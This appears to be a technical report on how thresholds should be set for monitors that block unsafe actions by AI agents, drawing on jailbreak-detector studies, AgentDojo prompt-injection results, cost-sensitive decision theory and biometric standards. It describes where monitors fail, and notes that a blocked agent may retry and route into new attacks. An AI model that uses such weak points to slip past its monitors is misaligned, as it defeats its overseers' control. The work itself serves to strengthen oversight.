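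At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor with the widest spread of unsafe scores catches almost ten times as many unsafe actions as the one with the narrowest, although all three monitors have the same AUROC. At 20%, the monitor with the narrowest spread catches the most. A wide spread puts some unsafe actions far above nearly all safe ones, where even a strict threshold catches them, while a narrow spread leaves most of them just above the bulk of the safe scores. Flagging the best band of scores, instead of everything above a single threshold, would raise the narrowest group's detection rate at 1% false alarms from 6.8% to only about 10.5%, so most of the gap comes from the overlap itself.

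Detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model produce content it would normally refuse) show gaps at least this large. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, using four language models and twelve families of jailbreak, and set the thresholds on prompts from real users. The MTK detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on the SAA family when it read signals from Llama-2. Two normal curves of equal width with that AUROC would give about 72% detection at 5% false alarms, but MTK detected only 11.4% of the jailbreaks.

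The scores of those jailbreaks were bunched just below the threshold. When the false alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection rose from 11.4% to 100%. An operator who knew this might accept the extra false alarms, but couldn't learn of the option from the AUROC or from the detection rate at one threshold. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for the family but detected only 0.2% of the jailbreaks in it.

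SAA attacks add a suffix to a harmful request. Tehabsim and colleagues combined the attack with 850 different requests and then removed the suffixes. On Llama-2, removing them raised the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.979, but raised detection at the 5% setting from 11.2% to 93.5%. The equal-width model predicts 89% detection at an AUROC of 0.979, which is close to the result for the plain requests, but it fails badly for the same requests with a suffix.

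AUROC can even rank two detectors in the wrong order for an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms. On Llama-2, windowed perplexity, a simple measure of how improbable a stretch of text is, had an average AUROC of only 0.574 across the twelve families, against 0.935 for MTK. But with thresholds set for 1% false alarms, perplexity detected more jailbreaks on average (17.1% against 12.5%) and produced fewer false alarms (0.6% against 1.4%). Perplexity caught every SAA prompt, presumably because the suffixes are such unusual text, but it did poorly on fluent attacks, and neither detector would be adequate alone.

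### Twenty-three models on AgentDojo's instructions

Ray's comparison of 23 language models is more relevant to agents' actions than results on jailbreak prompts, but the models rated only the text of 132 instructions, not full tool calls. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. If the scores followed two normal curves of equal width, that range would correspond to detecting between 4% and 21% of the attackers' instructions at a 1% false alarm rate.

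Ray's data include only 97 safe instructions, too few to check that directly, because a single false alarm already exceeds 1%. They do allow a check at the other end of the curve, where misses are rare. For Gemma-2-9B, which had an AUROC of 0.813, Ray set a threshold meant to keep misses to 10%. The actual miss rate was 1%, and Gemma flagged 78% of the users' instructions. The equal-width model gives 86% at that miss rate, which is within Ray's interval of 66% to 90%.

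Larger models did not reliably rank the instructions better. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Ray found no model better than Gemma-2-9B and only one worse, Llama-3.1-8B, and that difference held under one correction method but not another. The models may still differ in quality, because a typical comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.10 in AUROC. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take between 269 and 1,977 instructions.

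Converting an AUROC into a detection rate increases that uncertainty. For Gemma-2-9B alone, the 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.718 to 0.908, which under the equal-width model corresponds to detection rates from 7% to 33% at 1% false alarms. The real uncertainty is wider still, because three of the models had AUROCs of about 0.81 but ROC curves with visibly different shapes at low false alarm rates.

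Separation also depends on which actions a monitor is scoring, so anyone who quotes a separation has to say which actions it applies to. Ray ran Llama Guard 3, a widely available safety classifier, on the same instructions and on a separate set of 60 tool calls. It flagged 54% of the attackers' instructions with a 10% false alarm rate, which implies a d′ of about 1.4. It flagged 85% of the unsafe tool calls with a 9% false alarm rate, which implies a d′ of about 2.4.

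Ray therefore recommends stating a target as a pair of error rates, such as at most 5% misses and at most 10% false alarms. Under the equal-width model, this target requires an AUROC of 0.981. With curves of other shapes, a monitor could reach that AUROC and still fail to meet the target.

### Detection at thresholds set in advance

A ROC curve drawn from test data shows what the best threshold would have achieved in hindsight. An operator has to choose the threshold beforehand. Gao examined what happens then in four settings:

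- recognizing high-stakes inputs to a language model;
- predicting, before a small Llama model had written anything, whether it would refuse a request;
- predicting whether an agent in AgentDojo would carry out a planted instruction;
- predicting whether a browser agent in ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of web tasks, would fail.

In each setting, Gao tested a monitor based on the visible record, a probe on activations, and a combination of the two. The visible record was the text alone in the first setting and the text plus a larger language model's forecasts in the others. Gao set each threshold on separate safe examples, aiming for 95% confidence that the false alarm rate would stay at or below 5% or 10%, and then kept it fixed. The table gives the resulting false alarm and detection rates on the test data.

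| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | 5% budget: false alarms / detection | 10% budget: false alarms / detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Visible record | 0.940 | 0.3% / 37.8% | 5.0% / 66.6% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| | Both | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| Refusals | Visible record | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61.3% | 11.8% / 74.1% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
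| | Both | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Visible record | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5.3% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| | Both | 0.799 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| | Activations, averaged | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |
| Web tasks | Activations | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

Before looking at these results, Gao chose 80% detection as the minimum. No monitor reached it at either budget, and the reasons differ by setting.

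In the first two settings, the combined monitors did about as well as their AUROCs would predict, or better. On high-stakes inputs, the cautious threshold produced only 0.7% false alarms, far below the 5% budget. At that rate, two normal curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.957 would give 48% detection, but the monitor detected 64%. On refusals, the same curve model would give 57% detection at 2.4% false alarms, and the monitor detected 72%. These are respectable monitors, but they still miss about a third of their targets, as expected with an AUROC around 0.95 when false alarms must be rare.

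Some test requests in the refusal setting also appeared in the training data. Gao repeated the analysis on the 762 requests that did not, and the combined monitor's detection rate barely changed, at 71% and 77% for the two budgets.

The gap was widest on AgentDojo. The averaging probe mentioned earlier, which had an AUROC of 0.922, detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% budget and only four at 10%. This is partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold applied to whole cases of up to ten attempts and had to be above the highest safe score in nearly all of them. Gao also calculated the AUROC over whole cases for the other three monitors, and it was only about 0.80.

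Gao checked how much the grouping mattered by using fewer attempts per case and setting the thresholds again. At the 5% budget, the monitor based on the visible record caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt each, 6 of 31 with three, 3 of 33 with five and 2 of 38 with ten. The share caught fell as attempts increased, which fits the explanation, but the counts are small and Gao ran this check after seeing the main results. An operator whose agent retries failed tasks should expect worse detection than in a test on single attempts.

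The other three AgentDojo monitors had the opposite problem at the 10% budget. They caught more than half of the unsafe cases, but their false alarm rates were 18.7% to 20.0%, or 14 to 15 of 75 cases. Bad luck in choosing the threshold is unlikely to be the cause, because Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. Only the tasks differed, while the agent, code and thresholds stayed the same.

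For web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent safe examples, too few to certify a threshold at either budget. The procedure therefore set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm, so there was no operating point to report. Reporting a false alarm rate of zero would have been misleading, because a monitor that never raises an alarm also catches no unsafe actions.

Gao did not choose the four settings as a representative sample, and both agent settings used a single model with seven billion parameters. The audit therefore can't be used to estimate how often monitors fail in this way.

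### When blocking changes the next action

Every figure so far assumes that the monitor's decisions don't affect which actions the agent proposes, but a blocked agent may try something else. Ray describes two systems whose monitors have identical ROC curves and whose agents behave identically when nothing is blocked. After a block, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. No amount of data from unblocked runs can distinguish the two systems, so a ROC curve alone can't predict how much harm a monitor will prevent.

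Ray then ran AgentDojo with a monitor in place, using 949 episodes for each condition. Without a monitor, 45 attacks succeeded. A monitor built on a three-billion-parameter model reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A monitor built on a seven-billion-parameter model, with a higher threshold, blocked 12% of calls and left task completion almost unchanged at 24.3%. However, 30 attacks still succeeded, and the drop from 45 could be due to chance.

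Ray reran 389 matched episodes with and without each monitor to see whether blocking ever caused an attack to succeed. When the smaller model was the monitor, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. For the larger model, the counts were 29 and 22, so it seems to have redirected the agent into new attacks nearly as often as it stopped attacks.

In workspace, one of the four groups of tasks, none of the 560 episodes ended in a successful attack even without a monitor. The stricter monitor still blocked 85% of calls there, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

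## Where should the threshold go, given costs and rarity?

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on the base rate, the share of all proposed actions that are unsafe. Ray's stricter monitor prevented nothing in the workspace tasks, but it might be worth its interruptions at a company whose agents can empty a bank account.

### The expected-cost rule

Let C_false be the cost of blocking a safe action instead of allowing it, and C_miss the cost of allowing an unsafe action instead of blocking it. If an action has probability p of being unsafe, blocking it costs (1 − p) · C_false on average and allowing it costs p · C_miss. Blocking is at least as cheap when

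p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the operator should block any action with at least a 1 in 1,001 chance of being unsafe. Nearly all the actions blocked near that limit will be safe. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about card payments, where a bank can be right to refuse a large transaction even though it is most likely legitimate.

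Many monitors give a score that isn't a probability, so it helps to restate the rule in terms of the likelihood ratio L(x). The odds that an action is unsafe, p/(1 − p), equal L(x) · π/(1 − π), where π is the base rate. Substituting this into the rule gives: block when

L(x) ≥ K, where K = (C_false / C_miss) · (1 − π)/π

Rare harm raises K, so the monitor needs stronger evidence before it blocks. Costly misses lower K.

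Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* shows that, on an ROC plot, operating points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope K. The best threshold is where the highest such line touches the ROC curve. In the paper's example, negative cases outnumber positive ones five to one. The slope is 5 if both errors cost the same, and 1/5 if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, so these two cost ratios lead to quite different thresholds on the same curve.

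Rules that leave out costs still imply a value of K. One common rule picks the threshold with the largest sum of detection rate and true negative rate (the share of safe cases left alone). This rule minimizes cost only when K is 1, meaning that the extra cost of a miss exactly offsets the rarity of unsafe cases. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns) uses the rule in its introductory example, but its full method includes costs and base rates.

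Choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy gives missed unsafe actions and false alarms equal weight. When one action in 10,000 is unsafe, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. Accuracy was still the most common measure at two of the three machine learning conferences covered by *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to survey 2,610 papers.

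### A weak monitor and rare harm

For two normal curves of equal width, setting the likelihood ratio equal to K and solving for the score gives the best threshold:

t = d′/2 + ln(K)/d′

Take a weak monitor with d′ = 1, a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and a miss that costs 1,000 times as much as a false block. K is then 9,999/1,000, or about 10, and the threshold is 0.5 + 2.30 = 2.80. It flags 0.25% of safe actions and catches 3.6% of unsafe ones. With one false block as the unit of cost, the expected cost per action is

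0.9999 × 0.0025 + 0.0001 × 1,000 × 0.964 ≈ 0.099

Allowing every action has a cost of 0.100, and the best possible threshold lowers that cost by about 1%. The equal-error threshold has a cost of 0.339, more than three times that of having no monitor.

If a miss is instead weighted 100,000 times as heavily as a false block, the best threshold falls to −1.80. This threshold blocks 96.4% of safe actions and has a cost of 0.990, compared with 1.000 for blocking everything. The table also includes a case in between.

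| Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Safe actions flagged | Unsafe actions caught | Cost at best threshold | Allow everything | Block everything | Equal-error threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25% | 3.6% | 0.099 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.339 |
| 10,000 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 0.617 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.617 |
| 100,000 | 96.4% | 99.7% | 0.990 | 10.000 | 1.000 | 3.394 |

When scores overlap heavily, the best single threshold is often close to allowing everything or blocking everything, because the formula for t divides ln(K) by d′. A small d′ pushes the threshold far out whenever K differs much from 1. The weak monitor is worth using only in the middle row, where allowing everything and blocking everything cost the same and the monitor reduces that cost by 38%.

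A better monitor changes the picture quickly. With a miss at 1,000 false blocks, the best threshold costs 0.072 at d′ = 2 and 0.035 at d′ = 3. The two-pass classifier that Anthropic described, with 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses, would cost about 0.021, a saving of 79% over allowing everything. (The base rate and costs here are assumptions, and the miss rate comes from only 52 actions.)

Separations that large are unusual in other fields. Scurich and colleagues reproduce a table of published results in which d′ is about 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying a face, 2.0 for prostate cancer blood tests and between 1.5 and 2.7 for polygraphs. They note that researchers rarely report values of 3 or more.

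### Scores from data with a different base rate

Benchmarks usually contain far more unsafe actions than real use does, and a monitor that gives accurate probabilities on a benchmark will overstate the danger elsewhere. Elkan derives a correction. In terms of odds, it is

odds in use = benchmark odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [b/(1 − b)]

where b is the benchmark's base rate and π is the base rate in use.

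Suppose half of the benchmark's actions are unsafe. A score of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1 that an action is unsafe. If only 1 in 10,000 actions is unsafe, the same score means odds of 4 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.04%. If missing an unsafe action is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, the monitor should block an action only when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 0.1%, so it should allow this one. The 0.1% limit corresponds to a benchmark score of 0.909.

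Half of the twenty actions scored at the start of the report were unsafe. A threshold of 0.909 flags only one of the twenty, the unsafe action that scored 0.95. An operator who forgot the correction and applied the 0.1% limit directly to the scores would block all twenty.

The correction assumes that only the base rate differs and that safe and unsafe actions otherwise look the same in both places. This is a strong assumption for agents because their tools and tasks vary widely.

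*From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a methodology paper on the internal features of language models, gives an example in which an error that reaches a customer costs $50 and a false alarm costs $0.42. When 2% of cases contain an error, the cheapest monitor of those compared raises an alarm only when one internal feature is strongly active. At 20%, it becomes cheaper to raise an alarm when either that feature or a cruder check fires. This is the direction the rule predicts, since K falls from 0.41 to 0.03. But the paper also concludes that making misses much more expensive would favor requiring both checks to agree, which must be backwards, because requiring agreement can never catch more errors than accepting either signal.

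### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose agents propose 100,000 actions and 10 of them are unsafe. A monitor with a 0.4% false alarm rate and an 83% detection rate raises about 400 false alarms and catches about 8 unsafe actions, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. For half of its alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 12,000.

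*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through this problem for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small site that generates a million audit records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if the software detected every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only about two thirds of its alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. Raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce the share to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such software much more than the detection rate does.

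The argument depends partly on how people respond to alarms. Axelsson thought that operators would soon ignore a system whose alarms were wrong half the time, but he had to rely on studies of power stations and other plants because nobody had tested this for intrusion detection. Attackers can also exploit people's habit of ignoring alarms. Axelsson cites old security lore that an intruder should try to get around an electronic alarm during working hours, because staff who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax if it goes off.

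*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same problem by proposing policies of waiting before responding, since acting on every signal costs too much and ignoring the signals makes the system useless. Waiting could suit an agent editing files under version control, but not one about to send a payment.

Published figures for agent monitors can look much better than they would if unsafe behavior were rare, because it is common in the test data. *StepShield* (2026) reports that a language-model judge with 95.4% detection and 5.6% false alarms would have 60% of its alarms correct at the test set's base rate of 8.1%, which the paper calls realistic. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same error rates would make only about one alarm in 590 correct.

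Even on test data, many alarms are false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and data set. Depending on the combination, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were for safe records. True and false alarms often had similar scores, so a higher threshold would have removed many of both.

A monitor can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. In the example with 100,000 actions, the monitor catches 8.3 unsafe actions on average and blocks 400 safe ones, so it is better than no monitor if a miss does more harm than about 48 false blocks. If a person has to investigate each alarm, that may be too much work for the benefit, and the person may stop looking carefully. But if the agent handles most of the alarms itself, the burden is much smaller. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, Claude receives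 the reason and usually finds another route, so a false alarm typically leads to just one retry.

### False alarms over a whole task

As noted earlier, a false alarm rate of 5% per action gives a harmless task with ten independent checks a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. For a rate of p and n checks, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per check would give a 33% chance of at least one false alarm over a hundred independent checks. To keep that chance at 5% for a ten-action task, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per action. A monitor with d′ = 1 can achieve this only by missing about 94% of unsafe actions.

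Real checks are rarely independent, because a task that looks odd at one step tends to look odd at the next. Gao shows that, whatever the dependence, if each of n actions has a false alarm rate of p, the rate per task is between p and np. With ten actions at 5% each, the rate per task could be from 5% to 50%, so an operator has to measure it on whole tasks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false alarm risk at this level, as the chance that any step of a safe sequence triggers the alarm.

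The alarm rate that matters depends on what an alarm does. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe for spotting agents about to leak information. If an alarm sends one call to a reviewer, the rate per call determines the reviewer's workload. If an alarm halts the agent, the operator needs to know the share of episodes with at least one alarm, which can't be calculated from the rate per call because alarms cluster. A stricter threshold, set per episode, caught only 26% of leaking episodes by the time of the first leak, far fewer than the threshold set per call.

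Misses can accumulate too. If each unsafe attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the monitor, an agent that made three attempts would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through. Attempts at the same goal are probably not independent, since a monitor that flags one is likely to flag the next. Still, an operator has reason to limit retries. Anthropic's system stops the agent and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the process if no user is available.

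### Lower thresholds for higher stakes

The cost of a miss varies enormously from action to action, so a single threshold for all of them is wasteful. Elkan's card example shows how the best threshold changes with the amount at stake. Refusing a legitimate payment of x dollars costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance and the 2% it would have earned. Approving a fraudulent one loses x, plus a $20 benefit that the bank would have gained by refusing it. The bank should therefore refuse when the probability of fraud is at least

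(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

For a $100 payment this is 15.5%, and for a $10,000 payment it is 2.1%.

Reversibility matters because an operator can often repair a mistake easily if the agent's action can be undone. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and recommends stricter checks where actions are irreversible or the stakes are high. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) divides agents' actions into twelve classes, from reading records, through moving funds, to creating other agents. On this scale, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. But reading can still do harm because a disclosure can't be undone, and Partnership on AI counts access to sensitive personal or financial data as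 high-stakes.

Anthropic's coding agent already works roughly this way. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, and users can review the edits through version control. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. In effect, the system allows everything in some classes of action, blocks everything in others, and relies on the classifier for the rest. This is a sensible way to use a monitor whose scores overlap, because the best threshold is often one that allows or blocks nearly everything.

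*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared such policies in a simulation with 120,000 test actions in each of 20 runs. Of the actions, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. Each policy had the same computing budget for extra checks, sandbox runs and human approvals, but divided it differently.

| How the policy chose actions to check | Tasks with a seriously harmful error | Actions sent to a person |
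|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| Severity of the consequences | 4.38% | 13.8% |
| Probability × severity | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| CASEL, which also weighs the cost of each check | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, without matching the check to reversibility | 15.53% | 0% |

Taking severity into account more than halved the rate of serious harm. Ranking by severity alone gave the lowest rate of serious harm, but multiplying severity by probability gave lower total harm, which also counts smaller errors. The last row shows the results when the policy could only run an automatic check and could not use a sandbox or ask a person.

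Zhang and colleagues assume in their simulation that human approval removes 96% of failures and the automatic check only 58%, so the benefit of sending irreversible actions to people partly follows from these assumptions. They say they did not measure these effects. The ranking of policies somewhat supports taking stakes into account, but the percentages don't predict results in a real deployment.

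If the score isn't a probability, an operator also has to allow for a different base rate in each class of action. Suppose an unsafe payment does 100 times as much harm as an unsafe file edit but is 100 times rarer. If a false block does the same harm in both classes, K is nearly the same for both, so they need about the same likelihood-ratio threshold.

Classifying actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that a group of agents can together carry out an action that none could perform alone. One agent might retrieve account data while another sends messages, and a monitor that scores each step by its own stakes could let every step through.

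### When costs and base rates are unknown

An operator rarely knows the numbers the rule requires. The damage from a leaked password depends on who finds it, and records of past incidents leave out any that nobody noticed. The base rate may also change with the threshold, because attackers adapt. Scurich and colleagues report that US airport security selects low-risk passengers for faster screening partly at random, so that an adversary can't rely on any score to qualify. If the base rate were fixed, this randomness would only add to the expected cost, so it is worth using only if it deters attackers.

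Rough numbers are often enough, though. Provost and Fawcett recommend finding the range of conditions in which each operating point is the cheapest. Take the two operating points of Anthropic's classifier, the first pass alone (8.5% false alarms, 6.6% misses) and both passes together (0.4% and 17%). At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the cheapest choice is:

| Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Cheapest choice |
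|---|---|
| Below 48 | Allow everything |
| 48 to about 7,800 | Both passes |
| About 7,800 to 139,000 | First pass alone |
| Above 139,000 | Block everything |

An operator who believes that a miss is somewhere between 100 and 5,000 times as bad as a false block can choose both passes without a more precise estimate. The operator may not need a precise base rate either. If a miss is as bad as 600 false blocks, using both passes is the best choice at any base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The small sample matters more for the upper limit than for the lower one. If the two-pass system really missed 25% of unsafe actions, the lower limit would rise only from 48 to 53 false blocks per miss, but the upper limit, above which the first pass alone is better, would fall from 7,800 to about 4,400.

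Flores and colleagues propose comparing monitors by their expected cost, averaged over the range of cost ratios the operator finds plausible. The usual alternatives are to assume one exact ratio or to average over every possible ratio, including implausible ones.

Another approach is to set an error budget, in which the operator fixes a tolerable false alarm rate, say 1%, and accepts whatever detection rate results. Scurich and colleagues note that this avoids having to state how bad each kind of error is. The choice of budget still implies a judgment about that. With d′ = 1 and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a 1% budget is the best choice only if a miss is about 1,600 times as bad as a false block. An operator who finds that figure far too low or too high should change the budget.

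When harm is rare, some risk budgets barely constrain a monitor. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) considers the false omission rate, the share of allowed actions that are unsafe. If one action in 10,000 is unsafe, a monitor that allows everything has a false omission rate of 0.01%, which meets a 1% budget. An operator who uses this measure has to set the budget well below the base rate of unsafe actions.

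A more cautious operator can choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case cost. Suppose a miss costs as much as 1,000 false blocks and d′ is 1. If the base rate could be anything, this threshold blocks about 98% of safe actions, because nearly every action might be unsafe. If the base rate is assumed to be at most 1 in 1,000, the threshold blocks 31% of safe actions, and the expected cost is at most 0.617 false blocks per action. But with a monitor this weak, overestimating the base rate tenfold adds a lot to the cost. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the same threshold has an expected cost of 0.340 per action, compared with 0.100 for allowing everything.

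A limit on false alarms can also apply to the worst-affected group of tasks, since a few users may face many false alarms even when the average is acceptable. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the monitor based on the visible record had an overall false alarm rate of 2.7% at the 5% budget, but both of its false alarms occurred in the Slack tasks, where the rate was 14.3%. Two false alarms are too few to estimate a rate for Slack reliably, and most groups were too small for Gao to set and test separate limits.

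## How do biometric systems choose an operating point?

Biometric systems recognize people by traits such as fingerprints, faces and voices, and their designers have worked with overlapping scores for decades. Verification, in which the system checks a person's claimed identity, is the task most like an agent monitor's. BEAT's *Metrics for the evaluation of biometric performance*, a report from a European research project, distinguishes verification from identification, in which the system determines who the person is.

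### Genuine and impostor scores

When a person enrolls, the system stores a template, a digital summary of a trait such as a fingerprint. At each later attempt, it compares a new sample with the template and scores their similarity. If the score reaches the threshold, the system accepts the person.

Comparing two samples from the same person gives a genuine score, and comparing samples from two different people gives an impostor score. Genuine scores tend to be higher, but the two groups overlap. A wet finger or a dark room can lower a genuine score, and a resemblance between two strangers can raise an impostor score.

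The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor comparisons that the system accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that it rejects. They correspond to a monitor's errors as follows:

| Biometric verification | Agent oversight |
|---|---|
| Accepting an impostor (false match) | Letting an unsafe action through (miss) |
| Rejecting the real user (false non-match) | Flagging a safe action (false alarm) |

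A high biometric score supports accepting the person, while a high monitor score suggests that the action is unsafe. In authentication papers, "positive" tends to mean acceptance, so the false positive rate corresponds to a monitor's miss rate.

If a fingerprint scan fails, the user can usually try again. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the certification rules of an industry group that writes login standards, therefore counts errors over a whole transaction, which may include several attempts. It calls the resulting error rates the false accept rate and the false reject rate. These differ from per-attempt rates much as a monitor's false alarm rate per task differs from its rate per action.

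### Reading the equal error rate from a DET plot

The ROC curve of a good biometric system is hard to read because the low error rates of interest are squeezed into one corner. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 100%, error rates between 0.1% and 1% take up less than a hundredth of the length. Engineers therefore often use a detection error tradeoff (DET) plot, which puts one error rate on each axis and stretches the low end of both. On a DET axis from 0.1% to 50%, the same range takes up about a quarter.

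The stretching uses the inverse of the normal curve, Φ⁻¹, which turns curves into straight lines if the scores are normal. Suppose, as before, that safe scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unsafe scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a threshold t, the positions on the two axes are

x = Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate) = −t

y = Φ⁻¹(miss rate) = (t − μ)/σ

Replacing t with −x gives y = −(x + μ)/σ, a straight line with slope −1/σ. The equal error rate is the point where this line crosses the diagonal y = x:

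EER = Φ(−μ/(1 + σ))

With σ = 1, this is the earlier formula Φ(−d′/2). Real scores give a somewhat bent and jagged line, but the EER is still the error rate where the line crosses the diagonal.

The slope of a monitor's line on a DET plot matters as much as the monitor's EER. Two of the monitors compared earlier, whose unsafe scores had widths of 0.5 and 2, have the same AUROC and the same EER (14.6%). Their lines have slopes of −2 and −1/2 and cross at the EER, but at 1% false alarms the second monitor detects almost ten times as many unsafe actions as the first.

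If two systems' lines don't cross, the one with the lower EER is better at every operating point. If they do cross, the system with the lower EER can be worse at the false alarm rate an operator needs.

### Why the EER seldom sets the threshold

The equal error rate (EER) is convenient for research because it lets people compare systems whose scores are on different scales without first agreeing on how bad each type of error is. But an operator who sets the threshold there has made that judgment without meaning to. In a blog post, Cook calls the measure an "implicit loss function that nobody would consciously choose". Most people would find it worse to admit an intruder than to turn away a friend. Cook adds that the right threshold also depends on what share of the people trying to get in are intruders. Inside a secure building, nearly everyone at the door may belong there, while a public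 website may face more intruders than users.

When harm is rare, a weak monitor set at its equal-error threshold can be worse than no monitor, as in the earlier example.

The EER can also mislead someone choosing between two systems. *Robust Performance Metrics for Authentication Systems*, by Sugrim, Liu and colleagues (NDSS security conference, 2019), describes a developer who can accept at most 10% of impostors. The developer's current system, Touchalytics, recognizes people by how they use a touchscreen and has an EER of 0.198. A system based on signatures has a lower EER, 0.185, so the developer switches. At the 10% limit, the new system accepts 60% of real users, down from 80% with Touchalytics.

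The example shows that a system with a slightly lower EER can perform much worse at the operating point in use. It can't show which kind of biometric is better, because the two systems measure different behavior in different people. A third system, based on typing, was the best of the three at 10%, although it did not have the lowest EER. It would have been the worst for an application that could accept 30% of impostors.

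Sugrim and colleagues also surveyed 35 papers from 2016 to 2018 that proposed authentication systems. Only 16 included an ROC curve. Seven compared systems directly by a single summary number such as the EER, and 22 reported such a number, apparently expecting readers to use it for comparison.

The paper recommends publishing the ROC curve and a histogram of the raw scores for authorized and unauthorized users. The histogram shows how sensitive the error rates are to the threshold. For example, a histogram would have made it obvious that jailbreaks bunched just below the MTK detector's threshold.

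A 2016 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for both an EER and an FMR of 1 in 1,000 or better, according to Biometric Update's *NIST intros new changes to federal system authentication guidelines*. The current accuracy rules don't mention the EER.

### Fixing the false match rate

Biometric standards usually limit the false match rate (FMR), and developers then report the false non-match rate (FNMR), the share of genuine users their system rejects, at that limit. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require an FMR of at most 1 in 10,000 in every demographic group and recommend an FNMR below 5%.

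NIST prioritizes limiting false matches because a rejected user can often try again or log in another way. If a system has exactly these error rates and attempts are independent, allowing a second attempt cuts the share of genuine users who fail from 5% to 0.25%, while the share of impostors who succeed rises only from 0.01% to 0.02%. But an impostor who could make 100 attempts would have about a 1% chance of succeeding. NIST therefore allows five failures in a row, or ten if the system also checks for fakes, before it requires a delay of at least 30 seconds between attempts. After 50 failures, or 100 with that check, the system must turn off biometric login.

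The limit on false matches also depends on what the technology can do. NIST tightened its limit from 1 in 1,000 partly because systems had improved and partly to match other standards, including FIDO's (Biometric Update, *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*).

FIDO's limits vary with the number of people in the laboratory test:

| FIDO certification | People tested | False accept rate | False reject rate |
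|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric component, levels 1 and 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% |
| Biometric component, levels 1+ and 2+ | 245 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| Face check against an identity document, level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% |
| Face check against an identity document, level 2 | 100 | 1 in 3,000 | 5% or 7%, depending on the document image |

At component levels 1 and 2, vendors must also submit their own test data to support a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000. The vendor sets the threshold and can't change it during testing. The same threshold has to meet both limits. The upper end of an 80% confidence interval must stay under the limit. FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limit because results vary from one test to the next.

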